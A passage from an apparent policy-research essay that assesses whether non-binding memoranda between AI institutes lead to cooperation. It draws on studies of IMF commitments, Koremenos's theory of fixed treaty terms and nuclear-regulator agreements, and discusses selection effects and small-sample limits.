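Comparing the same pair of agencies before and after they sign a memorandum helps, because a friendship that stayed the same cannot explain a change in how much they cooperate. But agencies may sign when their cooperation is already growing. If a pair went from 10 exchanges to 15 in the year before signing and reached 20 the year after, the later increase might have happened without the memorandum.

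In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted a commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference arose because the countries that accepted the commitment were already less likely to impose restrictions. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that year by comparing similar countries, and still found that the commitment had an effect. These studies used decades of yearly records for many countries, and no comparable records exist for AI institutes.

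Selection can also make non-binding agreements look less effective than they are. A US antitrust official told Bradley and colleagues that his division tended to use non-binding memoranda with partners it knew less well, including China, India and Russia. He called the memoranda "trust-building exercises". A binding agreement might come later. A comparison of the two kinds would then probably show more cooperation under binding agreements, even if legal force made no difference.

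### End dates and renewal

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled the choice of a fixed term as a way for governments to deal with uncertainty about how an agreement's benefits will be divided in future. An end date lets them see how the agreement works and then renegotiate, but each renegotiation takes time and money.

The trade-off is easier to see in a simplified version with invented quantities. Suppose an agreement fits the partners' needs a little less well each year, so that the yearly loss grows by an amount *s*, and that renegotiating costs *k*. Over a term of *N* years, the average yearly cost is roughly

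*sN*/2 + *k*/*N*,

which is lowest when *N* = √(2*k*/*s*). If renegotiation takes eight weeks of staff time and the yearly loss grows by one week each year, the best term is four years. If the subject changes four times as fast, it is two years.

Koremenos tested her ideas on random samples from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. The sample in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) has 234 agreements. Random sampling helps because it includes routine agreements that researchers would be unlikely to choose for a case study. She found that governments were more likely to set a fixed term when they were more uncertain about the future. One of her main examples is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995, after seeing how it worked, the parties extended it indefinitely.

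Few subjects are as uncertain as AI, so her theory seems to predict short terms for the AI agreements. Yet the UK–Canada renewal, the Australia–Canada memorandum and the UK–Norway statement have no end date, probably because they are non-binding. An end date in a treaty protects a government from being stuck with a bad bargain, and a government that can stop cooperating whenever it likes doesn't need that protection.

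An end date could still be useful because it forces the partners to decide whether to continue. If a memorandum expires after three years, someone has to ask the testers whether it has been worth their time, whereas an open-ended one can go unused without anyone having to notice. Renewal alone would be weak evidence of continued cooperation, since ministers can renew a memorandum as easily as they signed it. Koremenos's samples also contain only binding agreements, and her data describe the terms of those agreements better than the work done under them.

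### Applying the results to technical agencies

None of these studies includes counts of routine exchanges between pairs of agencies, which IOSCO could produce by breaking down its yearly totals by country. The studies can therefore help with a first guess about whether an AI agreement is active, but they cannot show how much difference signing it made.

The AI agreements will also be too few for reliable statistics for some time. Suppose there were a dozen, each with the same 52% chance of being active as one of Gray's organisations. Chance alone could easily leave anywhere from three to nine active. Four would look like failure and eight like success, but neither count would be good evidence that AI agreements differ from Gray's organisations.

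The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files may already contain a better comparison. In 2013 the commission made arrangements with the Australian and Vietnamese regulators to exchange technical information on nuclear safety. Bradley and colleagues found that such texts vary little in content, but the Australian one is non-binding and the Vietnamese one is binding. A commission official told them that her office generally prefers binding agreements for sharing information because they put more emphasis on the commitment. If researchers could count what the commission sent and received under each of its arrangements, before and after signing, they could check whether she is right. They would still have to allow for differences between the partners, such as Australia's and Vietnam's different nuclear programmes and relations with Washington.
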